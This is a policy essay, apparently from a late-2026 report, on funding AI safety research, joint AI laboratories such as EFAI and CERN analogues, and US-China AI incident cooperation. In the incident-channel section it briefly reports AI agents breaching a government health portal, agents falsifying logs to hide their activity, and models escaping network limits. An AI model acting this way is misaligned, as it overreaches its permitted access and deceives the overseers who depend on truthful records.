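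The Allen Institute's open models also have both government and company funding. In 2025 the National Science Foundation promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for a five-year project that the institute leads with several universities. Nvidia has a commercial reason to want more open models, since most people would run them on its chips. This interest fits that of safety researchers, who need models whose inner workings they can study. The two interests could conflict if an open project produced a model too dangerous to publish, so its partners would be wise to agree beforehand on who could stop the release.

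### Whether company money shapes the research

The best evidence on how sponsorship affects research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those funded by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The difference did not seem to come from sloppier methods. Sponsors can get better results by choosing an easy comparison, such as a low dose of an older drug.

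The same thing could happen in AI safety. A company could fund tests of a risk it already controls well and ignore one it doesn't. AI research has no comparable body of paired studies, so nobody can say how large the effect is.

There is better evidence that companies affect which subjects researchers choose. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed a large collection of papers and found that company researchers covered a narrower range of topics than academics and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing. Research at some leading universities that worked closely with companies was also less varied. The study can't establish that company money caused this, because those universities may have attracted the money by already working on what companies wanted.

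A joint project with Meta shows how access can affect findings even when the researchers are careful. Before the 2020 US election, outside researchers worked with Meta's staff to study how its platforms affected politics. They took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, trusted the results but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff understood the data far better and controlled much of the work.

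One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with a simple chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its usual feed during the study to reduce misinformation, which may have made the normal feed look less harmful than it was. Even without bad faith, an AI company could similarly skew an academic study by updating a model's safeguards halfway through, so researchers should insist on a fixed version or a record of every change.

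The work by Baines and colleagues counts against the most cynical view, since a fund with money from OpenAI and Anthropic supported research that casts doubt on a method developers might want to rely on. But a government institute ran that fund, and the researchers worked on models they could download. Their position would have been weaker if one company had paid them and supplied the only copy of the model.

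Pooling money helps because no single donor can end a project by withdrawing, but it doesn't protect researchers from restrictions that all the donors would like. The Alignment Project could address this by writing a right to publish into every grant, allowing a short delay when a paper contains dangerous details or reveals a flaw that a developer needs time to fix.

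## Joint public-private laboratories

In a joint public-private laboratory, governments, companies and universities build AI together, so their researchers can examine its internals without an outside owner's permission. Grant-funded university researchers mostly study AI that others have built. Seven European countries announced a joint laboratory on 2 December 2026. Larger proposals have circulated for years, including a single world project that would replace every company's own attempt at AGI, but nobody has built any of them. The best evidence on how they might work comes from joint projects in particle physics, fusion power, microchips, genetics and satellites.

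### What the founders have to decide

A joint laboratory's mission largely determines how much funding and security it needs and how much it can publish. A laboratory for safety research can work on open-weight models with a few thousand processors and publish nearly everything. One that trains frontier models needs billions of euros a year and strong protection against theft. Publishing its weights would make its most dangerous model available to anyone, so founders who promise both frontier models and open science will eventually have to choose between them.

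Members can contribute cash, computing time, equipment or staff. Governments find it easier to promise time on a computer they already own than cash, but the laboratory can't pay salaries with computing time. Governments also like to have some of the work done in their own countries, where voters can see it, although a single site is easier to guard. Companies contribute more readily if they can own or license the results, while universities want to publish them.

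Adding members to a joint laboratory brings more money and legitimacy, but it also complicates the decision to stop a dangerous project. If any member can veto a training run, a single cautious country can block a dangerous one, but a hostile country can also block safe ones. If stopping takes a majority, a project that worries only a few members will go ahead. Somebody on site also needs the power to shut a model down immediately, because one that starts breaking into outside computers could do harm before the laboratory's council next meets.

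### Four proposals

People use the phrase "CERN for AI", a reference to the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, for quite different things. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* mentions a "CERN for AI in Science", which the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed in March 2024, and an older "AI moonshot" from a confederation of European laboratories. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) applies the comparison to four planned "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. A gigafactory provides computing for other people's projects, so it lacks CERN's main feature, a shared research programme.

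The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European laboratory that would develop its own trustworthy frontier AI. In 2024 it estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. One reason for using public money is that European developers already depend on foreign investors. CEPS noted in *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a €600 million funding round for France's Mistral had drawn largely on North American companies. The physics laboratory CERN has a partnership with Mistral, but that is a much simpler arrangement than an AI laboratory owned by several countries.

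Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing a single, highly secure institution to develop advanced AI and a moratorium on such work everywhere else. The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A leading AI power would face the same suspicion if it kept its best models while others gave up theirs.

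Belfield proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to carry out frontier training runs at well-guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot project and grow if the pilot went well. The partnership would then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would join mainly to get advanced chips, an incentive that would attract allies more than the leading American companies, which already have the chips.

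In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, suggested the satellite consortium Intelsat as a model for AGI. The United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat in 1964. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, held 61% of the shares and ran the system. Votes were proportional to shares, and important decisions needed the support of Comsat plus partners with another 12.5%, so the United States could block any decision but couldn't make important ones alone. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped each member's share of the votes at 40%.

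Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969. Smaller countries accepted American control because they would otherwise have had no satellites for years, and they gained influence later. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. The comparison with AGI is weakest on power, because a country with 61% of the only AGI might be able to use it to dominate its partners, which it couldn't do with 61% of a telephone satellite, and might then refuse to dilute its share.

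| | European CERN for AI | MAGIC | US-led allied partnership | Intelsat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Trustworthy AI, or AI for science | Develop advanced AI safely | Carry out frontier training runs | Develop AGI and share its use |
| Members | EU countries, perhaps with Britain, Canada and Switzerland | Countries that accept the moratorium | The United States, allies and companies | The United States and allies first, others later |
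| Money | Public and private | Member governments | Governments and companies, rising after a pilot | Investment by each member |
| Control | Shared among European members | Shared among member states | Led by the United States | Votes in proportion to investment |
| Other AGI projects | Continue | Stop | Join over time | Members give up rival projects |

Only MAGIC would end competition from the start, but it would also be the hardest to enforce. Inspectors would have to find secret training runs anywhere in the world. These runs would need scarce chips, which would help inspectors, though Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken this advantage.

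### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a smaller, more practical version of a CERN for AI. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission at a summit in Paris. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the resources for its first phase at more than €1 billion. The laboratory is for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs more computing than a university can provide.

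Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. They include AMD, an American chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Part of the pledge will come as computing time and engineering help, Libnanews reports, and the partners haven't said how much each will give or how much will be cash. The full pledge, including the non-cash part, averages €160 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent the equivalent of all five years' funding on compute and infrastructure about every eight days.

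The public contribution is less certain. The Élysée writes that the countries are "planning" to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, while Libnanews and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* report that they are still studying the possibility. At an assumed rental price of €2 per GPU-hour, the computing would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private pledge. Nobody has announced which machines would supply it or how the countries would divide the cost.

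The governments plan to put their computing into a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that three or more EU countries can form with the Commission's approval. The Commission has promised to speed up that approval. More countries can join, though EU members must keep a majority of the votes. The consortium will be the shareholder of the laboratory, a separate non-profit European company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing among them.

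An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research subjects and the rules for allocating public computing. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck institutes, Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich and Piotr Sankowski, who runs a Polish AI institute. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee serve in a personal capacity. The laboratory should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027, when the organisers also expect to announce more contributors.

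This structure lets scientists choose projects without asking seven governments each time. It also gives the governments considerable power over the laboratory, because they own it through the consortium and supply its computers. Libnanews mentions no special procedure for stopping a dangerous project. The laboratory could presumably cancel one, and the consortium could withhold computing time, but it would be better to agree on a procedure before the first large training run.

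The planned subjects are models that predict how the physical world responds to an action, new ways for machines to learn, simulation, and tools for scientific research, but not safety. EFAI seems to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had meant to launch in early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* urged the founders of that earlier project to concentrate on AI that people can understand and control. It also recommended that the laboratory do security-sensitive work in-house, which is hard to combine with EFAI's promise of open science.

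The founders haven't decided on licences for the laboratory's findings, models or weights. They hope to support both start-ups and open science, but an investor may want exclusive rights to a result that a university wants everyone to use. The laboratory could publish most of its work and make exceptions for dangerous models, but it would need a rule for deciding which models are dangerous.

Independence from other countries is a large part of EFAI's appeal. At the same summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). European customers had lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks that June. EFAI will reduce Europe's dependence on other countries but not end it, because one of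 its founding partners is an American chipmaker.

### What the computing could train

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 processors running all year. That is roughly a ninth of a planned gigafactory. To compare it with company training runs, assume that each processor completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about what Meta achieved with Nvidia's H100 when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. The calculation is then:

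100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations = 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs any more. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 in 2025. Belfield considered a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations possible by 2030, which is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. This implies growth of about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would be roughly 2 × 10²⁷ operations at the end of 2026.

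| Training run | Operations | Time on EFAI's planned computing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7 weeks |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 years |
| Largest run at the end of 2026, if the trend held | 2 × 10²⁷ | 14 years |
| Largest run Belfield considered possible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1,400 years |

Newer chips might be two or three times as fast as the H100, which would shorten these times without changing the conclusion. EFAI couldn't train one of today's largest language models even with all its computing, although Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a laboratory for frontier models. To use a year's processor hours in a three-month run, EFAI would need about 46,000 processors working together. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's most powerful public supercomputer, has about 24,000.

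The same computing power is ample for research on new methods. EFAI could run 1,000 experiments a year with 100,000 GPU-hours each. If its researchers found a much more efficient way to train AI, they could also build more than the table suggests. But the companies could copy a published method and run it on far more chips, so open science might help EFAI's competitors more than it helps Europe.

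### Delay, cost and parts that don't fit

CERN is the usual model because it has kept rival nations working together since 1954. It now has about two dozen member countries and employs or hosts people of more than 100 nationalities. Members pay in proportion to national income, and each has one vote in the council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. In 1993 it gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which a CERN scientist had invented to help physicists share documents.

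CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, still took much longer to build than planned. CERN approved it in 1994 and aimed to start it in 2005. Costs rose by hundreds of millions of Swiss francs, and the first beam circulated only in September 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault wrecked dozens of magnets and shut the machine down for over a year, but the members kept paying. The United States had tried to build an even larger collider alone, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

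ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows the risk of having members contribute parts instead of money. Gorbachev and Reagan discussed the project in 1985, but the seven members (China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) didn't sign the agreement until 2006. They planned to start the reactor in 2016 and expected construction to cost around €5 billion. By 2024 the cost had reached roughly €20 billion. ITER's managers then postponed the start of research to 2034 and added another €5 billion to the cost.

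ITER's members supply most of their contributions as finished parts, because each wants its own industry to learn to make them. In 2022 the project found that sections of the reactor vessel didn't match closely enough to weld, and that cooling pipes had cracked. ITER's director couldn't simply switch to a better supplier, because the parts were a member's contribution. EFAI could face a milder version of this problem if it receives computing in small blocks on different machines, with AMD chips in one country and Nvidia chips in another. Software can compensate for some of these differences, but large training runs need many similar processors with fast connections between them.

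Neither project's pace would suit AI. The frontier model that EFAI's founders had in mind when they began planning will be out of date before the laboratory opens. The Centre for Future Generations recommends against deciding by consensus, which it blames for problems in earlier European ventures. Majority voting would speed up a laboratory's decisions but wouldn't shorten the years governments usually spend agreeing to set one up.

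### Bringing in industry

CERN mostly treats companies as suppliers. It designed the main magnets for the Large Hadron Collider, built prototypes with industry, then ordered the 1,232 final magnets from three European manufacturers. CERN could do this because it knew more about such magnets than the companies did. A public AI laboratory would start out knowing less than the companies, since the most experienced people already work for them.

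Fourteen competing American chipmakers founded SEMATECH as equal partners in 1987, after Japanese companies had overtaken them. The US Defense Department paid about half of the consortium's yearly budget of $200 million. The members lent engineers to a joint factory in Texas but soon proved unwilling to share their best production methods, so SEMATECH shifted to helping the suppliers that made equipment for all of them. Two smaller members, Micron and LSI Logic, left in 1992.

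American chipmakers regained the lead from Japan at about that time, though a trade agreement and competition from South Korea also hurt the Japanese companies. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996) estimated that SEMATECH's members cut their total research spending by about $300 million. This was a saving if the companies had stopped duplicating each other's work. A joint AI laboratory would have to watch for similar cuts in its members' safety research, because a company might leave safety to the laboratory and move its own researchers to building stronger models.

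SEMATECH's change of direction suggests that AI competitors could most easily share work on secure data centres, tools for examining models and ways to prove that a model is the one the testers approved. All of them need these, and a joint laboratory could develop them without requiring any company to give up its lead. Companies are unlikely to bring their best training methods to such a laboratory.

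### When to publish immediately

The Human Genome Project solved the problem of ownership with a simple rule. In 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that their laboratories would publish longer stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours, before writing a paper or applying for a patent. This stopped laboratories from withholding data and helped them avoid repeating each other's work. The public project ran from 1990 to 2003, spanned 20 centres in six countries and finished two years early for slightly less than its planned $3 billion.

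Competition also helped, because the public laboratories sped up after a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome faster. Celera could use the public data while keeping its own behind a paywall for a time. The economist Heidi Williams (2013) found 20–30% less later research and product development on genes that Celera had sequenced first than on other genes, and the gap persisted after Celera's data became public.

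EFAI could adopt the 24-hour rule for much of its scientific work, including failed experiments. The rule suits AI models less well, because a DNA sequence can't do anything by itself, while a powerful model can help with a cyberattack as soon as somebody downloads it. A laboratory could publish its data and methods promptly but test each model before releasing the weights. A method that greatly increased a model's dangerous abilities would also need checking before publication.

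### One AGI project or several

People who want to centralise AGI research mainly hope to end the race to build it. In the race models, fewer teams usually meant less risk, and a single project would have no competitors. It could also bring the best safety researchers together and give them all access to the training records that companies now keep from each other. Belfield expects a joint project to be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than projects run by large companies or single states.

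A single project might also be easier to protect. RAND, a research institute, has a scale of five security levels for AI developers. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top level, meant to resist the most capable states, is very expensive, and governments could more easily build it for one project than for five companies. But a thief who broke into a single project would get everything, while a thief who broke into one of several companies would get only that company's secrets, though those might be nearly as useful.

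The strongest argument against centralising is that it would concentrate power. Today competitors, customers with alternatives and the government can all restrain a company that misuses its models. A single government-owned AGI project would face much less restraint. Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. They were unsure whether merging would reduce racing or improve security.

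Multinational control would help only if it worked in a crisis. Votes in a council would give members little control if the host government took over the data centre. Members could divide the digital keys that unlock the model so that no country could run it alone, but the host would still have the chips and most of the staff. This problem is particularly relevant to US-led projects, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity and would be the natural host.

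A project run by the United States and its allies might also intensify the race with China. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Chinese government would see an allied project in much the same way, whatever its founders intended. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase, which would give China years to build a competing project. Starting those talks alongside the pilot would make the plan less threatening.

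A joint laboratory's slowness is a disadvantage only if its rivals keep working. If MAGIC replaced them all and took ten years longer to build AGI, many safety researchers would consider the delay an advantage. But a cautious laboratory that merely joined the existing companies would fall behind and have little influence over the leaders' behaviour. Worse, a well-funded newcomer could make the leaders hurry. EFAI is too small to have that effect by itself, but at the speed assumed above, a full gigafactory could complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, close to the trend for today's largest training runs. Science|Business reported that Bálint Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations thought the EU's €200 billion AI investment plan was about the right size to win Europe a place in global AI development. An industry association complained that none of the plan's public funding was new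 money.

A joint laboratory can be useful without building AGI. It could pool safety researchers from several countries and leave the frontier models to companies, though it would then need the companies' permission to study their best ones. EFAI could support some of this work. If the seven governments reserved a tenth of its planned computing for safety research, that would provide 10 million GPU-hours a year, as much as 1,000 of the largest quick grants on Britain's Isambard-AI.

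## Cooperation between the United States and China

The United States and China share much less about AI with each other than the seven European governments behind EFAI plan to. Scientists from the two countries have met regularly since 2023. In September 2026 their governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but the channel for these warnings still wasn't working in mid-November.

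### Talks between experts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track II meetings, in which participants speak only for themselves. Most are Chinese and Western scientists, and a few are former officials. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. By July 2025 the group had also met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

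The participants signed a statement at each meeting. In Beijing they named five "red lines" for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, and misleading their designers about any of these. In Venice they asked governments to agree on minimum preparations for an AI emergency, such as registering powerful models.

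It is hard to trace any policy to these statements. The 2026 incident channel resembles what the scientists wanted in Venice, but officials attributed it to alarm over an Anthropic model. The evidence of influence is slightly stronger for a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its participants were discussing AI's military risks in 2019, five years before the two presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

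Companies have joined such talks too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of the American and Chinese governments.

### Chinese institutions and rules

China has no single equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, state laboratories and think tanks. It mainly represents China in discussions abroad, while members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do the research and testing. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, decides which chatbots companies may offer to the Chinese public.

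That approval is compulsory, unlike government testing in the United States. Since August 2023, developers have had to assess a public chatbot's security before launch. The technical standard lists 31 risks and requires that at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions be acceptable. Most of the risks concern what the chatbot tells people, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination or business secrets, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

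More recent Chinese documents cover risks closer to those that concern Western institutes. A government standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and its second version, a year later, pays more attention to loss of human control and to AI helping people develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised an industry association that they would test their models for safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for frontier risks in July 2025. The frameworks and the companies' commitments are all voluntary.

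President Trump told CBS News in November 2026 that China had no guardrails except what President Xi wants. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) points to China's complex rules on AI and to Chinese companies that are reducing their models' hacking skills. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But American security firms have reported that Kimi models found ways to get online when they weren't supposed to, and that users could trick them into giving recipes for biological weapons.

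China also wants a larger role in writing international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, that would help developing countries share in the technology. The same week, the White House published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The new organization could reach many countries that belong to neither the Network nor Pax Silica. But it would do little for cooperation between the two main AI powers unless the United States joined, which is unlikely while Washington rejects global governance of AI.

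### Official talks from 2023 to 2026

The two governments held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and followed them with a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who were in Geneva recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

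The United States still secured one agreement with China. In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The wording covers the decision to launch but leaves open whether AI may, for example, analyse the satellite data that warns of an attack.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't think there would be such discussions if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US,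 China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as telling reporters, "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats." The US trade representative said the talks didn't cover chip export controls, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but didn't mention the American proposal.

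Before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, but each government then published a summary announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese government writes "AI".

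### The incident channel

Neither summary defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering the other country's computer systems without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include research accidents and deliberate attacks that use AI.

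| Question | What the governments had made public by mid-November | What specialists suggest |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | US officials: a serious incident involving a country's AI models that could affect national security. China: no definition | A break-in by an agent; serious harm, such as a hospital shutdown; an attack that uses AI |
| Who calls whom? | Nothing | Technical staff at safety institutes or new regulators; the leaders if nuclear command systems are involved |
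| How soon? | Bessent: swiftly | No fixed deadline |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Agree beforehand on how each side should respond |

The definition of an incident that requires a call matters because minor cases are already common. In October 2026, a group of investigators reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent blamed unintended browsing during evaluations of other companies' models and found no evidence of deliberate targeting. Officials would soon stop paying attention if every such case required a call, but if calls were required only for events as serious as a hospital shutdown, the first might come after people had died.

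An American company's agent could break into a Chinese hospital's records during a test, much as an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health data portal in June 2026. Before the US could alert China, the company would have to notice the break-in, which could be difficult. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The company would then have to tell the US government, and Triolo thinks both countries need domestic rules requiring such reports before the channel can work. California's law generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, which is too slow to prevent a misunderstanding in Beijing. An American official would then have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to raise with China, and know whom to call.

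The Chinese official who answered would also need a reason to believe it was an accident, since a government that had attacked the hospital deliberately would make the same excuse. The American side could make its call more credible by sending the network addresses the agent was using, so that the hospital could block them, and later sending a record of what the agent did. A company might resist sharing that record because it could reveal how advanced an unreleased model was. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives will depend on how well both sides protect such sensitive information.

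On 16 November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel wasn't operational and that senior officials still relied on direct contact with each other. The governments had left the details for the Shenzhen summit later that week. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

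Less than two months had passed since the September summit, so the delay wasn't remarkable. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline ten weeks after agreeing to it in 1963, but that mostly required installing a teleprinter at each end. They didn't agree until 1971 to report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The AI channel won't be much use without a similar agreement on which incidents to report.

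### The plan to exchange testing methods

Bessent announced a second project on 10 November. He expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list this project, so it may have been only an American hope. Neither government has announced any result.

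The United States would have to leave out its most sensitive method, the classified hacking test behind the 30-day review. It could discuss the Network's guide, which Chinese testers can already download, and explain how its institutes check for bugs or grade answers in several languages. Bucknall and colleagues also rank general protocols like these as the safest subject for rivals. In return, China could explain how the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for frontier risks. China's long experience with compulsory chatbot checks would be less useful to American testers, because so many of the checks concern political content.

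### What the governments wrote down in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The governments' written accounts contain much less:

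| Subject | What American officials said | What the governments put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump: he and Xi would set some up jointly | No details |
| Military AI | Bessent: humans should always be involved, and AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own | China: the two countries should keep AI under human control, with no mention of limits on weapons |
| Incident channel | Bessent, before the summit: the talks would work out how to send warnings | September summaries: agreement to set it up |
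| Testing methods | Bessent, before the summit: an exchange of best practices | Not in China's summary of the dialogue |
| AI in nuclear command | No agreement announced | Not among the reported points of the joint statement with Russia |

Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons because it also covers other military operations, but it is much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. An army could claim to comply under either reading, but under the first, AI could choose hundreds of targets after one human decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

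The nuclear item is a missed opportunity. Before the summit, Зеркало.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that American, Chinese and Russian officials were discussing AI in nuclear command systems as a possible area of agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement promising talks on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) doesn't list AI among its main points. The new talks could still address AI, and the 2024 wording would give them a starting point.

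Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. That gives them an early chance to publish a threshold for the incident channel, or at least to name the offices at each end.

### How rivals measured each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, then spent more than a decade arguing about how to check compliance. The Soviet government preferred to estimate an explosion's size from the seismic waves it sends through the ground. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, faster for a larger explosion, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable gets shorter.

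Private experts acted before the governments did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. In 1988 the governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured one of the other's explosions. Soviet scientists took their equipment to Nevada in August, and American scientists took theirs to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. They used both methods at both sites.

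The cable could also be used for spying, because it could pick up electrical signals from the bomb that revealed something about its design. The two sides therefore agreed on equipment that blocked those signals but let through the measurements of the shock wave. The visitors never saw inside the canister that held the bomb.

The experiment helped the governments agree on detailed rules for measuring each other's tests, and the 1974 treaty took effect in December 1990. It also gave seismologists a Soviet explosion of known size to check their formulas against. The rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does, so analysts who applied Nevada's figures to Soviet tests had overestimated their size. The Network's first exercise corrected a similar error in its maths scores.

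American and Chinese institutes could begin by each running the same harmless test on the same open-weight model and comparing scores, which would not reveal either side's secrets. To test a closed model, the testing institute could bring its questions to the owner's computers, where software that both sides had inspected would release only the final score.

The comparison with software fails in several places:

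- An explosion has one true size, whereas an AI model's score depends on how the testers set up the test and on whether the model recognises it as one.
- Sensors abroad can detect a large nuclear test. They can't detect a company training another model in secret. A digital fingerprint can prove that two copies of a model are identical but reveals nothing about models the owner hasn't declared.
- A crushed cable teaches nobody to build a bomb, whereas a good hacking test can help a developer train a better hacker.
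- The two governments owned the bombs, but private companies own most frontier models and would have to consent or be forced to take part.
- The treaty already set a limit of 150 kilotons. No American-Chinese agreement sets a limit on what an AI model may be able to do.

Research could address some of these problems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that even a US government project to build AGI develop ways to verify limits on AI, including controls built into chips, and work with other countries on common verification standards. The 1974 treaty took effect 16 years after it was signed, and this work would also take time, which is an argument for starting before the two governments have anything to verify.

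### Whether narrow cooperation is worth it

Sceptics doubt that the two countries can share anything useful while one accuses the other of theft. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation and added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless. If the accusation is true, giving Chinese testers access to closed American models would be reckless, but exchanging written methods would be much less risky.

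Chip controls are the other obvious obstacle. They dominated the failed talks in Geneva, and the United States tightened them again days before the Shenzhen summit. Leaving them out of the talks, as the American side did in September, lets officials discuss safety without first settling the trade dispute. But Beijing then gets nothing it particularly wants, so Chinese officials may see little reason to disclose an embarrassing accident. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are already afraid of revealing anything that might hurt their reputation.

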